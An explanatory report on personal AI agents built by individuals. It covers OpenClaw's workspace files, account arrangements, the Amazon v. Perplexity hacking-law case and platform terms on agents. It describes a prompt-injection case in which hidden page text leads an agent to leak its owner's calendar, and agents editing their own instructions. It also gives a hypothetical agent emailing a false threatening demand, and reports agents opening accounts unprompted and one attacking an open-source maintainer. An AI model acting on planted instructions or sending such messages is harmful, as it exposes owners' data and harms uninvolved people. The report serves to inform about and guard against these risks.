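# Personal AI agents built by individuals: risks to other people, platforms and social trust

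## What a self-built personal agent is and in whose name it acts

A personal AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that one person has connected to tools and accounts so it can act as well as answer questions. It can read and send email, post in a group chat, fill in a web form or pay for a flight. Its owner is the person who sets it up and can change or stop it. Large companies launched several such agents for the general public in September 2026, but hobbyists had been building their own since late 2025, mostly with free software. Anyone with a coding assistant can now build one.

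Much of the early commentary dealt with dangers to the owner, such as leaked passwords and unexpectedly large bills. An agent that sends email also reaches people who never agreed to deal with it. Their options for responding to a false or unwanted message depend a good deal on whose account the agent used.

### Building one in an afternoon

The best-known tool for building a personal agent is OpenClaw, a free agent framework, meaning software that connects a model to memory, tools, schedules and messaging channels. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and it became popular after a post on the forum Hacker News in late January 2026. Hobbyists wanted a separate machine to run their agents day and night, and Mac Mini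 computers sold out. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and a foundation now runs the project, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026).

OpenClaw contains no language model of its own, so the owner starts by choosing one. The set-up program described in OpenClaw's *Onboarding overview* looks for access the owner already has, such as a ChatGPT login, a paid key from Anthropic or a model running on the owner's computer, and tests it by asking the model for a reply. It can then set up the gateway, a background program that passes messages between the model, the tools and the chat apps. The next step is to connect chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, iMessage or Microsoft Teams. Add-ons called skills let the agent handle mail, calendars or the lights at home. Dozens are included, and users have added hundreds more, some of them malicious, to a public directory.

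Instead of using a framework, an owner can also have a coding assistant write the connecting code, such as a script that fetches new mail, passes it to a model and sends the reply. Alexander Embiricos, who leads enterprise products at OpenAI, told a conference in October 2026 that people could, with more work, get much of what the company's new consumer agent does from Codex, its coding tool (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника*).

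A general-purpose model becomes one person's agent mostly through a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* explains what each file is for.

| File | What it holds | When the model should read it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, rules and priorities | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
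| Daily memory log | Notes on the day, one file per date | Today's and yesterday's, at the start of a session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Only in the private conversation with the owner |

Another file, IDENTITY.md, gives the agent a name, a manner and an emoji. Some of the material in these files concerns other people, such as notes on the owner's relationships with friends and colleagues, who had no say in the matter.

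The files guide the model but cannot force it to comply. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the notes on tools in AGENTS.md do not control which tools the agent has. If an owner writes "never email my landlord" there, the model will probably comply, but an agent with no way to send mail cannot email the landlord regardless of its instructions.

The agent can also rewrite its own instructions. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the starting text for a new agent, invites the model to update the file as it learns "who you are" and asks it to tell the user about any change, but that request is only a line in the same file. An owner who doesn't reread the folder may, after some months, be running an agent whose instructions differ from the ones they wrote.

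Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a question, a new OpenClaw agent checks every 30 minutes by default for anything that needs attention. By default, it reports what it finds only to the owner, in a private message, and sends nothing if it finds nothing. Until recently, the agent took its list of things to check from a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The sample list in the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* began with a quick scan for anything urgent in the owner's inboxes. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the check is now an ordinary scheduled job, which the owner can edit or delete. Whether the agent also answers the mail it finds depends on its tools and instructions.

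Nothing requires the owner to approve each action. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, compared OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in early 2026. It reports that ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval before sending an email and refused bank transfers altogether, while OpenClaw enforced no approval step once the owner had set goals and permissions. The current SOUL.md template sensibly advises the agent to check before public or outbound actions "nobody asked for", but does not enforce this.

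### Passwords, tokens and planted instructions

The crude way to give an agent access to its owner's accounts is credential sharing, in which the owner hands over the username and password and the agent can do whatever the owner can. Suppose someone gives an agent a webmail password so that it can clear out newsletters. To the mail host, the agent's login looks like an ordinary login by the customer. The agent can also delete the whole mailbox, write to everyone in the address book and, since many services send password-reset links by email, get into other accounts.

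A delegated token is a revocable key that lets software do a limited set of things without the account password. The same person could issue a token that permits reading and labelling mail but not sending it, and cancel it from the account settings. The host can also tell which piece of software is using the token. But a token that allows sending mail usually allows sending anything to anybody.

Commercial agents use both methods. Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, lets people choose whether it may only read their email or also send it, and lets them disconnect a service at any time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It can also log in with passwords people supply. Meta keeps these in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. This makes it harder for the agent to leak a password, but it doesn't help a shop tell the agent from its customer,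 because the shop still sees only the customer's login.

Prompt injection turns this access against the owner. An attacker puts instructions into material that an agent is likely to read, and the agent follows them, as Goldman (2026) explains in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*. This works because a language model receives its owner's requests and the contents of a web page in the same stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, gave Goldman the example of an agent that visits a restaurant's reservation page while it has access to its owner's calendar. If hidden text on the page tells visiting agents to paste the coming week's appointments into the "special requests" box, the restaurant's site collects those appointments, including the names of everyone the owner plans to meet.

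Trend Micro notes that any agent controlled by a language model has this weakness, whichever framework it runs on. An access token with narrow permissions limits the damage, since an agent that cannot send mail cannot forward the mailbox to an attacker. Letting the agent edit its own instruction files increases the danger, because it can copy a planted instruction into them, where the instruction remains after the conversation ends.

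Shea-Blymyer told Goldman that more access makes these systems more interesting and more dangerous. Owners have still given their agents a lot of access, in some cases to their bank accounts.

### One email, three arrangements

Suppose an agent goes through the old travel bookings of its owner, Ruth. It misreads one and concludes that a guesthouse in Porto owes her a deposit of 180 euros. While Ruth is asleep, it emails the guesthouse keeper to demand the money and mentions that a bad review may follow. The agent could have sent this email in three ways.

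In the owner's account arrangement, the agent acts through Ruth's own login. The keeper sees her name and usual address, so he has good reason to think she wrote the threat, unless the message includes a disclosure, a statement that an AI agent wrote it. He can complain to Ruth by replying, although the agent may read the reply first and answer it. He can also report the message to her mail host. Ruth can stop the agent by cancelling its token, changing her password or shutting the program down. The host can stop it only by suspending or restricting an account that Ruth uses herself, or by blocking the agent's token if it has one. The keeper is still better placed than he might be, because even if he is wrong about who wrote the email, he knows whose name is on it and can hold a real customer responsible for it.

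With a named assistant account, the agent has its own address, and the sender line or signature identifies it as an AI agent acting for Ruth and includes her contact details. The keeper now has grounds to suspect a software error and can write to Ruth directly. If she doesn't react, the mail host can close the assistant's account and leave hers open. But Ruth wrote the label herself, and mail hosts don't generally check such statements, so a swindler could just as easily open an account and label it as Ruth's assistant.

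An unlinked account also belongs to the agent alone, but nothing public ties it to a person. The keeper gets a demand from "Kestrel", or from an invented human name, at a free mail service. If he replies, his message reaches the agent and perhaps nobody else. He can otherwise only turn to the mail host, which may hold a phone number from the sign-up but has little reason to give it to a stranger. Ruth can still switch the agent off if she notices what it is doing. The host can close the account, but Ruth or the agent can then open another. Agents may need little help to open accounts. *Agents Unleashed* mentions a user who woke to a phone call from his agent and said that it had registered the number by itself. In February 2026, an agent used an unlinked account to publish an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library.

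An agent can disclose in every message that it is an AI without saying who owns it. For example, OpenClaw's July documentation shows how to give an agent its own bot account on Telegram. People who meet the agent there can tell it is software, but the account is still unlinked to an owner unless its profile names one.

The claim that an agent "has its own identity" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean only that the agent has a persona. People can name their Muse agent and design an avatar for it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and an OpenClaw agent has a recorded name and emoji, but either may send email from its owner's address. The claim can also mean that the agent has an account labelled as an assistant's, or one that can't be traced to anyone. One agent may combine these arrangements, using its owner's login for email and a bot account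 for chat.

An agent's persona can easily differ from the account it uses, as OpenClaw's templates show. In July 2026, OpenClaw's SOUL.md template included the line "You're not the user's voice" and an instruction to be careful in group chats. Under the current wording, the agent is instructed to speak as itself in groups unless the user asks it to post on their behalf. But if the agent uses its owner's login in a family chat, whatever it writes "as itself" appears under the owner's name.

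### Who else had a hand in the email

Ruth is the owner, and the guesthouse keeper is the third party. Three other parties helped produce or carry the message, and each had some power over it.

The model provider is the company or group that supplies the language model. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider processed the text of the threat and could cut off Ruth's access. But the keeper cannot tell which provider to contact, because an email does not show which model wrote it. If Ruth runs a freely available model on her own computer, which OpenClaw supports, no provider sees any of the text.

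The framework developer, here the OpenClaw project, set the defaults: the 30-minute check, the template's advice to check before acting and the absence of a compulsory approval step. It can change these for future users but has less control over existing agents, because the set-up program adds template files only where they are missing. Better wording in a later template won't by itself change the instructions Ruth's agent already has.

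Platforms are the services on which an agent acts through an account, such as the mail host here, or a messaging app, shop, code host or bank elsewhere. They can set terms of use and suspend accounts. How much they can tell about an agent depends on how its owner gives it access. An agent that logs in with its owner's password looks like the owner, while a token or a separate account gives the platform a way to recognise the agent.

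### How many there are, and what the large companies sell

Nobody has published a reliable count of self-built agents. *Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw was installed millions of times within days of its breakthrough, and that users sent more than a million agents to open accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site meant for agents. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week. Despite that headline, the number of downloads isn't the number of people, because one owner may install the software on several machines or update it every few days. Some owners may also give it up after an evening, and one person can register any number of agents on Moltbook. The project also has more than 390,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars measure interest more than use. These figures show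 that a great many people have tried self-built agents, but not how many have one running today.

Figures for the commercial products are a little firmer. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, free for most uses, and it drew over 500,000 users in its first week, with more than 250,000 using it daily, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, observed that Muse still topped Apple's App Store six weeks after launch, but that most people still had no idea what to do with such assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September, presents dots as "always-on agents". They require a ChatGPT plan that costs at least 100 dollars a month, according to Сизов, and they schedule meetings, arrange travel and handle workplace tasks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots,"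 OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, found that both products can access their users' email, logins and calendars. ClawBeat's *The tech battle to build your AI assistant* (2026) also lists Grok Bot from SpaceXAI, a reworked Siri from Apple, and Instinct, a start-up's assistant that comes with its own email addresses and can make phone calls.

These products resemble the agents that hobbyists build. Muse has a SOUL.md file nearly identical to OpenClaw's, and Meta has acknowledged OpenClaw's influence. They differ in who runs the agent and who can overrule it. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, where a separate supervising agent must approve everything it sends to the internet, and it asks its user before it emails anyone or buys anything. A self-built agent runs on a machine its owner controls, with whatever checks the owner put in, and no company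 takes complaints about it. These differences may matter less to the guesthouse keeper. If Ruth taps "approve" without reading closely, the email Muse sends from her address looks the same to him as one from an agent she built herself.

A company's customer-service bot speaks in the company's name, on its own website or phone line, to people who got in touch first. A customer who gets a wrong answer knows which company to blame. A personal agent, by contrast, contacts people who were not expecting it, and may not name a company or person responsible for it.

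### Five views on who should control it and answer for it

Some people see the agent as its owner's tool, like a mail program or a hired typist, and think the owner should be free to decide what it does and through which account. Others would let platforms decide which agents may enter and on what terms, since platforms run the services and have to deal with abuse. A third view is that whoever sets an agent loose should pay for the harm it does, including harm the owner neither intended nor foresaw. A fourth is that suppliers of models and agent software should have duties too, because their defaults shape what thousands of inexperienced owners run. And some hold that none of this can work unless every agent is traceable to a person, so that anyone it affects can always find out, at least through an intermediary, who is responsible for it.

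## The view that an agent is its owner's tool

People who see a personal agent as its owner's tool start from what the owner is already allowed to do. A customer with a shop account may log in, compare prices and buy a kettle. A browser helps with this, a password manager fills in the login, and a screen reader lets a blind customer hear the page and press its buttons. Few people think the shop should choose the browser or the screen reader. On this view, an agent that does the same clicking is another such program, and the account holder should choose it.

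This view amounts to a claim that people have a right to delegate. On this view, a shop that lets a customer in has permitted what the customer does there, and handing some of the work to software changes only the method. The weak point is the assumption that permission never depends on the method. Someone may send a friend to collect a parcel but not to take a driving test, because the examiner cares who is driving. Shops that object to agents are in effect saying that they care whether the customer or an agent does the shopping.

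The fullest statements of the view come from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop. In its opening brief, as described in Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), Perplexity argued that an agent sent to Amazon's store acts no differently from a person visiting with a browser. Several civil liberties groups supported Perplexity as amici, outsiders who file arguments in a case. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is mostly about journalists and researchers who use software to study discrimination on housing and job sites or misinformation on social networks. Such software generally does what a person could do by hand, given enough time. The brief quotes an earlier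 court decision that compared using it to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed jointly with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and three other organisations, puts more weight on competition. It warns against giving companies a veto over how the public uses information on their websites, which they could use to block tools that don't suit their business. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

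### How Comet shops, and why Amazon sued

Comet runs on the user's computer and loads pages as any browser does. Suppose a user asks Comet's assistant to find a kettle. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to open the second result. The assistant carries that out, the browser requests the next page, and the process repeats until the task is done. According to the EFF's brief, the user's Amazon password stays on the user's computer and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

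Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to name the assistant in the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. That label would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and sued in November 2025. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

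On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win, because it had refused permission and the customers' consent did not change that. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a June post by Kieran McCarthy, criticised her for ignoring what was new in the case, which was that the agent was acting as the user's delegate. The order had little practical effect because two appeals judges suspended it just over a week after she issued it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

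### The anti-hacking statute

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian law. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, two years after a narrower predecessor, to address computer break-ins. According to the EFF's brief, one committee report cited the film *War Games*, in which a teenager hacks into a military supercomputer, and another cited a real gang of adolescents who got into a cancer centre's radiation records for 6,000 patients.

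The part of the statute at issue makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. A victim can also sue if the losses reach 5,000 dollars within a year. Because the same wording applies to prosecutions and private lawsuits, a ruling about a shopping assistant also helps decide who can be charged with hacking.

Courts have read those words narrowly in recent years. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorisation by looking it up for an improper purpose, only by entering a part of the system that is closed to them. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorised access, because public pages are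 open to anyone. The EFF argued that most Amazon pages are public in the same sense. That may be true of product pages, but an agent has to be logged in to see past orders or pay from a customer's account.

Amazon's most helpful precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it accessed their Facebook accounts and used them to send messages promoting itself. It continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule as letting a platform revoke an outside company's access even where users have willingly shared their credentials. If that rule covered agents, an owner's permission would not be enough for an agent to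 keep using a platform that had revoked its access.

### The appeals court's answer

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself, according to a news report on Stockopedia. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. On 4 August the three judges rejected the idea that Perplexity had entered the computers itself and vacated the injunction.

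Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the panel reached this result in two steps, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The panel first found that Perplexity's own servers did not communicate with Amazon's. It then considered whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers by using the assistant as its instrument, and concluded that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entry. The assistant could not be the one that entered either, because the statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel was therefore left with the user as the one who gained access.

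The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, pointing out that the earlier court had concentrated on authorisation and had assumed that the company gained access to Facebook's servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The judges thought a closer match was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already delivered to the user's computer. Comet's assistant is more active than that extension, since it can click and buy, but in both cases the company's servers had no direct contact with the platform's. A company that logs in to customers' accounts from its own servers after the platform has told it to stop still has good reason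 to worry about *Power Ventures*.

The rule of lenity also counted against Amazon. Under this rule, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the panel feared that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It argued, for example, that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer. The Californian claim failed along with the federal one because, although California's law defines access more broadly, liability still depends on who gains or causes it.

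On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

Jake Karr, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the August decision "a win for user control". The decision supports the idea that the user is the one acting, but it does not establish a right to delegate. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in using hacking law to keep Perplexity's assistant out. It did not hold that Amazon must let the assistant in, and it added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

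### An agent left running for days

Comet's assistant acts when its user asks for something, whereas a self-built agent may work overnight on instructions its owner wrote months earlier. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the panel found Comet's assistant could not operate wholly independently, because it needed both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Cooley's lawyers think the result could be different for an agent with more autonomy or more direct contact with a website's servers.

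A self-built agent is in a fairly strong position on the question of who contacts a shop's servers. If Ruth, the owner whose agent wrote to a guesthouse in Porto, runs OpenClaw on her home computer, that computer contacts the shop. Her model provider receives the page's content and sends back the next step, much as Perplexity does, and the OpenClaw project need not receive anything. The provider and the project have at least as good an argument as Perplexity that they never entered the shop's computers. Muse is in a weaker position because it runs in Meta's cloud, and Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections of that kind. A hobbyist who rents a cloud server falls somewhere in between.

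User direction is harder. Suppose Ruth tells her agent on Monday to buy printer paper from a particular shop if the price falls below 20 euros, and it does so on Thursday while she is on a plane. She chose the shop, the goods and the limit, so it would be odd to say anyone else bought the paper. The delay makes little difference, just as a standing order at a bank is still the customer's payment months later. But suppose she had only asked it to keep the household supplied, and on Thursday it logs in to a wholesaler's site she has never heard of, using a password it found in her old mail. The CFAA requires intentional access, and Ruth had no intentions about that site.

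Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The panel did not need to answer, because it treated the assistant as its user's tool. In the wholesaler case, a court could find that Ruth's general instruction was enough to show intent, that the model provider was in control, or that nobody intentionally gained access. Finding the provider in control seems unlikely for a self-built agent, since an owner's inattention doesn't give the provider any more control. If the agent was following an instruction that a stranger had planted in a web page, the stranger is the obvious person to pursue. The agent is then its owner's tool in the sense that the owner installed it, but it was serving the stranger's purposes.

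How long an agent runs probably matters less than how much its owner left it to decide. No court has yet ruled on an agent that chose its own destinations.

### The claims that remain

The August ruling, made at an early stage of the case, assessed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed. Amazon's hacking claims continue in the district court, and the panel did not consider a separate CFAA fraud provision that Amazon had not pressed on appeal, according to HaystackID. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel also asked who gained access rather than whether Amazon had authorised it. Appeals courts elsewhere in the United States can take a different view of both questions.

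A platform can also sue for breach of contract if its terms forbid agents, or for trespass to chattels, a state-law claim for interfering with someone's property, in this case the platform's servers. Wilson Sonsini also lists tortious interference, which means wrongly disrupting someone's business relationships, and violation of the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. Ropes & Gray adds unfair competition.

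A company can win under the CFAA and still lose on these claims. After hiQ won its appeal over LinkedIn profiles, the district court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a judgment against hiQ for 500,000 dollars and a permanent ban. Amazon seems to have learned from that case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September 2026 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The appeals court's ruling depended heavily on what those servers do, so a finding that the court had the facts wrong could matter a good deal. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, again citing conditions that its customers had accepted.

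### If the owner acts, the owner answers

A contract claim would be against the customer, who agreed to the terms. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced. But Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog where the post appeared, asked in an added comment what the decision meant for Perplexity's users. If it is the users who enter Amazon's computers, Amazon might bring its claims against them. Goldman saw no easy answer. People could face serious legal risk if they had to check every website's terms before visiting, but Amazon had made its wishes clear, and the law has some reason to respect them.

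People who let an agent use their own account have a decent defence against a hacking claim, because the platform gave them the login. That does not help them much if the complaint is about what the agent did after logging in. The argument that protects Perplexity treats the user as the one who acts, and it is hard to see why that should apply only to purchases. If Ruth tells Amazon that she is the shopper and the agent is merely her software, she can't credibly tell the guesthouse keeper that the software sent the threat and she had nothing to do with it.

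The view appeals to the keeper partly because it gives him a person to hold to account. How much Ruth should pay for harm she could not have foreseen is a separate question, and others may share responsibility for it. The panel expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for what its assistant does under tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs.

Goldman also recalled a 2007 case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, in which a company supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce seats and kept helping them by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against the supplier on several legal theories. Goldman suspected that courts would now look more closely at how much a supplier does for its users, and would treat a supplier that does enough as the one acting. The owner of a self-built agent is less able to shift responsibility to a supplier,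 because the owner chose the model, wrote the instructions and granted the access.

### People who did not choose the tool

The strongest objection is that *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned customers, their own accounts and a company that sells to them. The guesthouse keeper has no account with Ruth and offered her agent nothing. When it writes to him, her freedom to choose her software takes up his time and causes him worry. The usual comparisons to a screen reader or an ordinary mail program no longer fit, because a screen reader doesn't compose demands and a mail program sends what its user typed.

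The principle that people may automate what they may do by hand also leaves out the effort of doing it by hand. Because a letter is a nuisance to write, Ruth might check the booking before writing one stiff letter about a deposit. Her agent can send 200 overnight without checking any bookings. Similarly, in *Power Ventures*, the users had agreed to the promotional messages but the recipients had not. The court based its decision on Facebook's refusal of permission, so any protection the recipients got came through the platform's interest in its own computers.

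The civil liberties groups wrote about browsing and research rather than unsolicited mail, but their briefs suggest a reply. The EFF quotes a 1984 congressional report that distinguished breaking into a computer, which hacking law is meant to address, from using one to commit another offence, as a robber might use a gun. A fraudulent demand is fraud whether a person or a program wrote it, and other laws cover threats, defamation and spam. Penalising the conduct leaves the tool available to the blind shopper and the reporter, who have done nothing wrong. Giving platforms more control might not help the keeper anyway, since keeping agents out of Amazon's store, as Amazon wanted, would not have stopped one from emailing him.

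This reply is persuasive for deliberate wrongs but much less so for mistakes. If Ruth uses an agent to swindle guesthouses, she is a swindler, and it makes no difference that she used software. But fraud generally requires an intention to deceive, and Ruth was asleep while her agent misread a booking. A false demand that would be a crime if she had knowingly written it may be no offence if the agent sends it by mistake. The keeper could perhaps sue for his wasted morning, but few people would take a stranger in another country to court over that.

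The reply also assumes that he can find her. If the agent wrote from an account that isn't linked to her, he doesn't know who is supposed to answer for it. Someone who holds the tool view could accept that people who send software to deal with others must do so under their own names, since the freedom to choose one's software doesn't obviously include a freedom to hide behind it. Perplexity's refusal to label Comet's assistant suggests that some would reject this condition, at least where the other side would use the label to block the agent.

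## The view that platforms should decide which agents may enter

Amazon requires agents to identify themselves whenever they use its store, which Perplexity declined to have Comet's assistant do. Amazon may still turn away an agent that identifies itself, without giving a reason. People who side with the platforms accept this. They argue that a platform should decide which software may act on its service, and on what terms, because it builds the service, pays to run it and hears from its members when something goes wrong.

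Platforms don't need anti-hacking law to decide which agents may enter. The appeals court that ruled for Perplexity in August left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that contracts with users may now matter more to companies that want to control agents. Few customers read those contracts, and the terms differ considerably between platforms.

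### What platforms want to protect

If an agent misreads an eBay listing and buys a used lens that doesn't fit its owner's camera, the seller packs it, posts it, gets it back a week later and may have lost a buyer who wanted it. The seller never agreed to deal with an agent and will probably complain to eBay. In a statement quoted by CX Network, eBay argued that its rules on agents keep interactions "predictable and safe" and allow it to protect buyers and sellers and apply usage limits.

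Platforms also have trouble telling an agent from a thief. The first signs of a stolen password are often an unfamiliar device, a login at an odd hour and unusually fast browsing for that customer. An agent on a rented server produces the same signs. Blocking these logins keeps thieves out, but it also locks out customers who have merely automated a weekly order. Labelling agents doesn't solve the problem, because a thief's software can use the same label. Delegated tokens would help, but if a shop doesn't offer them, customers can only give their agents a password.

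Agents can also put more load on a platform than human shoppers do. Someone comparing kettles looks at a few dozen pages, while an agent can check the same listing every minute for a month. The platform pays for the extra traffic and also deals with the agent's mistakes. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use*, which tracks changes to those terms, shows that in September 2026 customers still accepted responsibility for everything done under their account or password. Even so, a customer whose agent orders 40 kettles by mistake will ask Amazon for a refund.

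These arguments work best where one company can see both sides of a transaction, as eBay can with a buyer and a seller, and less well for email. When Ruth's agent wrote to the guesthouse in Porto, the keeper's email provider saw only a message from an ordinary address. Each provider sets terms for its own customers and has no contract with the other's.

### What the terms forbid

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) had a section on agents in May 2025, which was still in the version of 14 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026). Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* compares the old and new wording of eBay's user agreement. The table compares these with other services' terms. The rows for LinkedIn, WhatsApp, Gmail and GitHub describe the terms at the start of 2026. The last two rows are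 based on Google's terms for its coding tool Antigravity and on Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*. They concern the supply of the model rather than a place where an agent meets other people.

| Service | What the terms bar | What they allow | Penalty | The company's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's store | Agents that hide what they are, or that Amazon has told to stop | Agents that name themselves in every request, within any limits Amazon sets | Blocking; closure of the account | No written exemption, but Amazon decides which agents to stop |
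| eBay | Buy-for-me agents, bots run by language models, other automated access | Anything eBay has expressly permitted | Suspension or closure of the account | eBay can permit its own |
| LinkedIn | Scraping; unauthorised bots that post, message or add contacts | Software LinkedIn has authorised | Restriction or closure of the account | LinkedIn can authorise its own |
| WhatsApp, personal account | Automated and bulk messages | Businesses may automate through a separate interface | Suspension of the account | Meta AI is part of the app |
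| Gmail | Spam; opening accounts by automated means | Software using a token the customer issued, within sending limits | Suspension of the account | Gemini is part of the service |
| GitHub | Accounts that bots open | A machine account that a human sets up and answers for | Suspension of the account | Copilot is part of the service |
| Google Antigravity | Using its login in outside software such as OpenClaw | Separate developer access to the same models | Suspension or termination | The login is for Google's own tool |
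| Claude subscriptions | Outside developers sending users' requests through subscription logins | Keys that charge for use; Anthropic's own apps | Enforcement, possibly without notice | The subscription covers them |

Amazon's definition of an agent includes any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for somebody, which could arguably cover a browser extension that tries out discount codes. An agent must identify itself and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. It must not imitate the speed or pattern of a person's typing, or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep computers out. These are mostly rules against deception, and the guesthouse keeper might want the same rules for email.

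An agent that follows all of Amazon's rules for agents still gains no right to enter, because Amazon can limit any agent at its sole discretion. The permission that the same document gives customers to use the site also does not cover collecting product listings or prices. An honest, labelled agent may therefore break the conditions by noting the price of a kettle to compare it with another shop's.

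Amazon has applied similar rules to its sellers since March 2026. It told them in a notice that all AI agents must identify themselves as automated, follow a new policy and stop when Amazon asks. One seller asked in a forum thread whether a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon for sellers counts as an agent. Amazon had not replied in the thread when PPC Land published *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*.

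eBay's earlier agreement already barred robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without permission. The version that took effect on 20 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*, adds buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models and any process that tries to place orders without human review. An owner might conclude from the last item that her agent may shop as long as she approves each order. That probably doesn't help her, because the general ban still covers the browsing that comes before the order. The new wording gives customers clearer warning, but it bans little that the old wording didn't. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) found much the same language in eBay's robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, which a visitor can simply ignore.

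GitHub is more accommodating. It lets a person run a machine account if they accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for what it does. This is close to a named assistant account, except that GitHub doesn't make the owner's name public. People may therefore be unable to tell who owns an agent that turns up in their projects, even if it follows the rules.

A hobbyist has no comparable option on LinkedIn or in a personal WhatsApp account, yet OpenClaw offers WhatsApp as one of its standard channels. An agent that only messages its owner there is unlikely to bother anyone. If it also answers the owner's friends, it seems to break WhatsApp's ban on automated messages, which many owners have probably never read.

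### Limits on subscriptions to AI models

Model providers also control access. Several sell both a flat-price monthly subscription and API access billed per request, and people with busy agents prefer the flat price. The Next Web reports that an OpenClaw agent running by itself can make thousands of requests a day, which uses far more computing power than a person chatting with a model.

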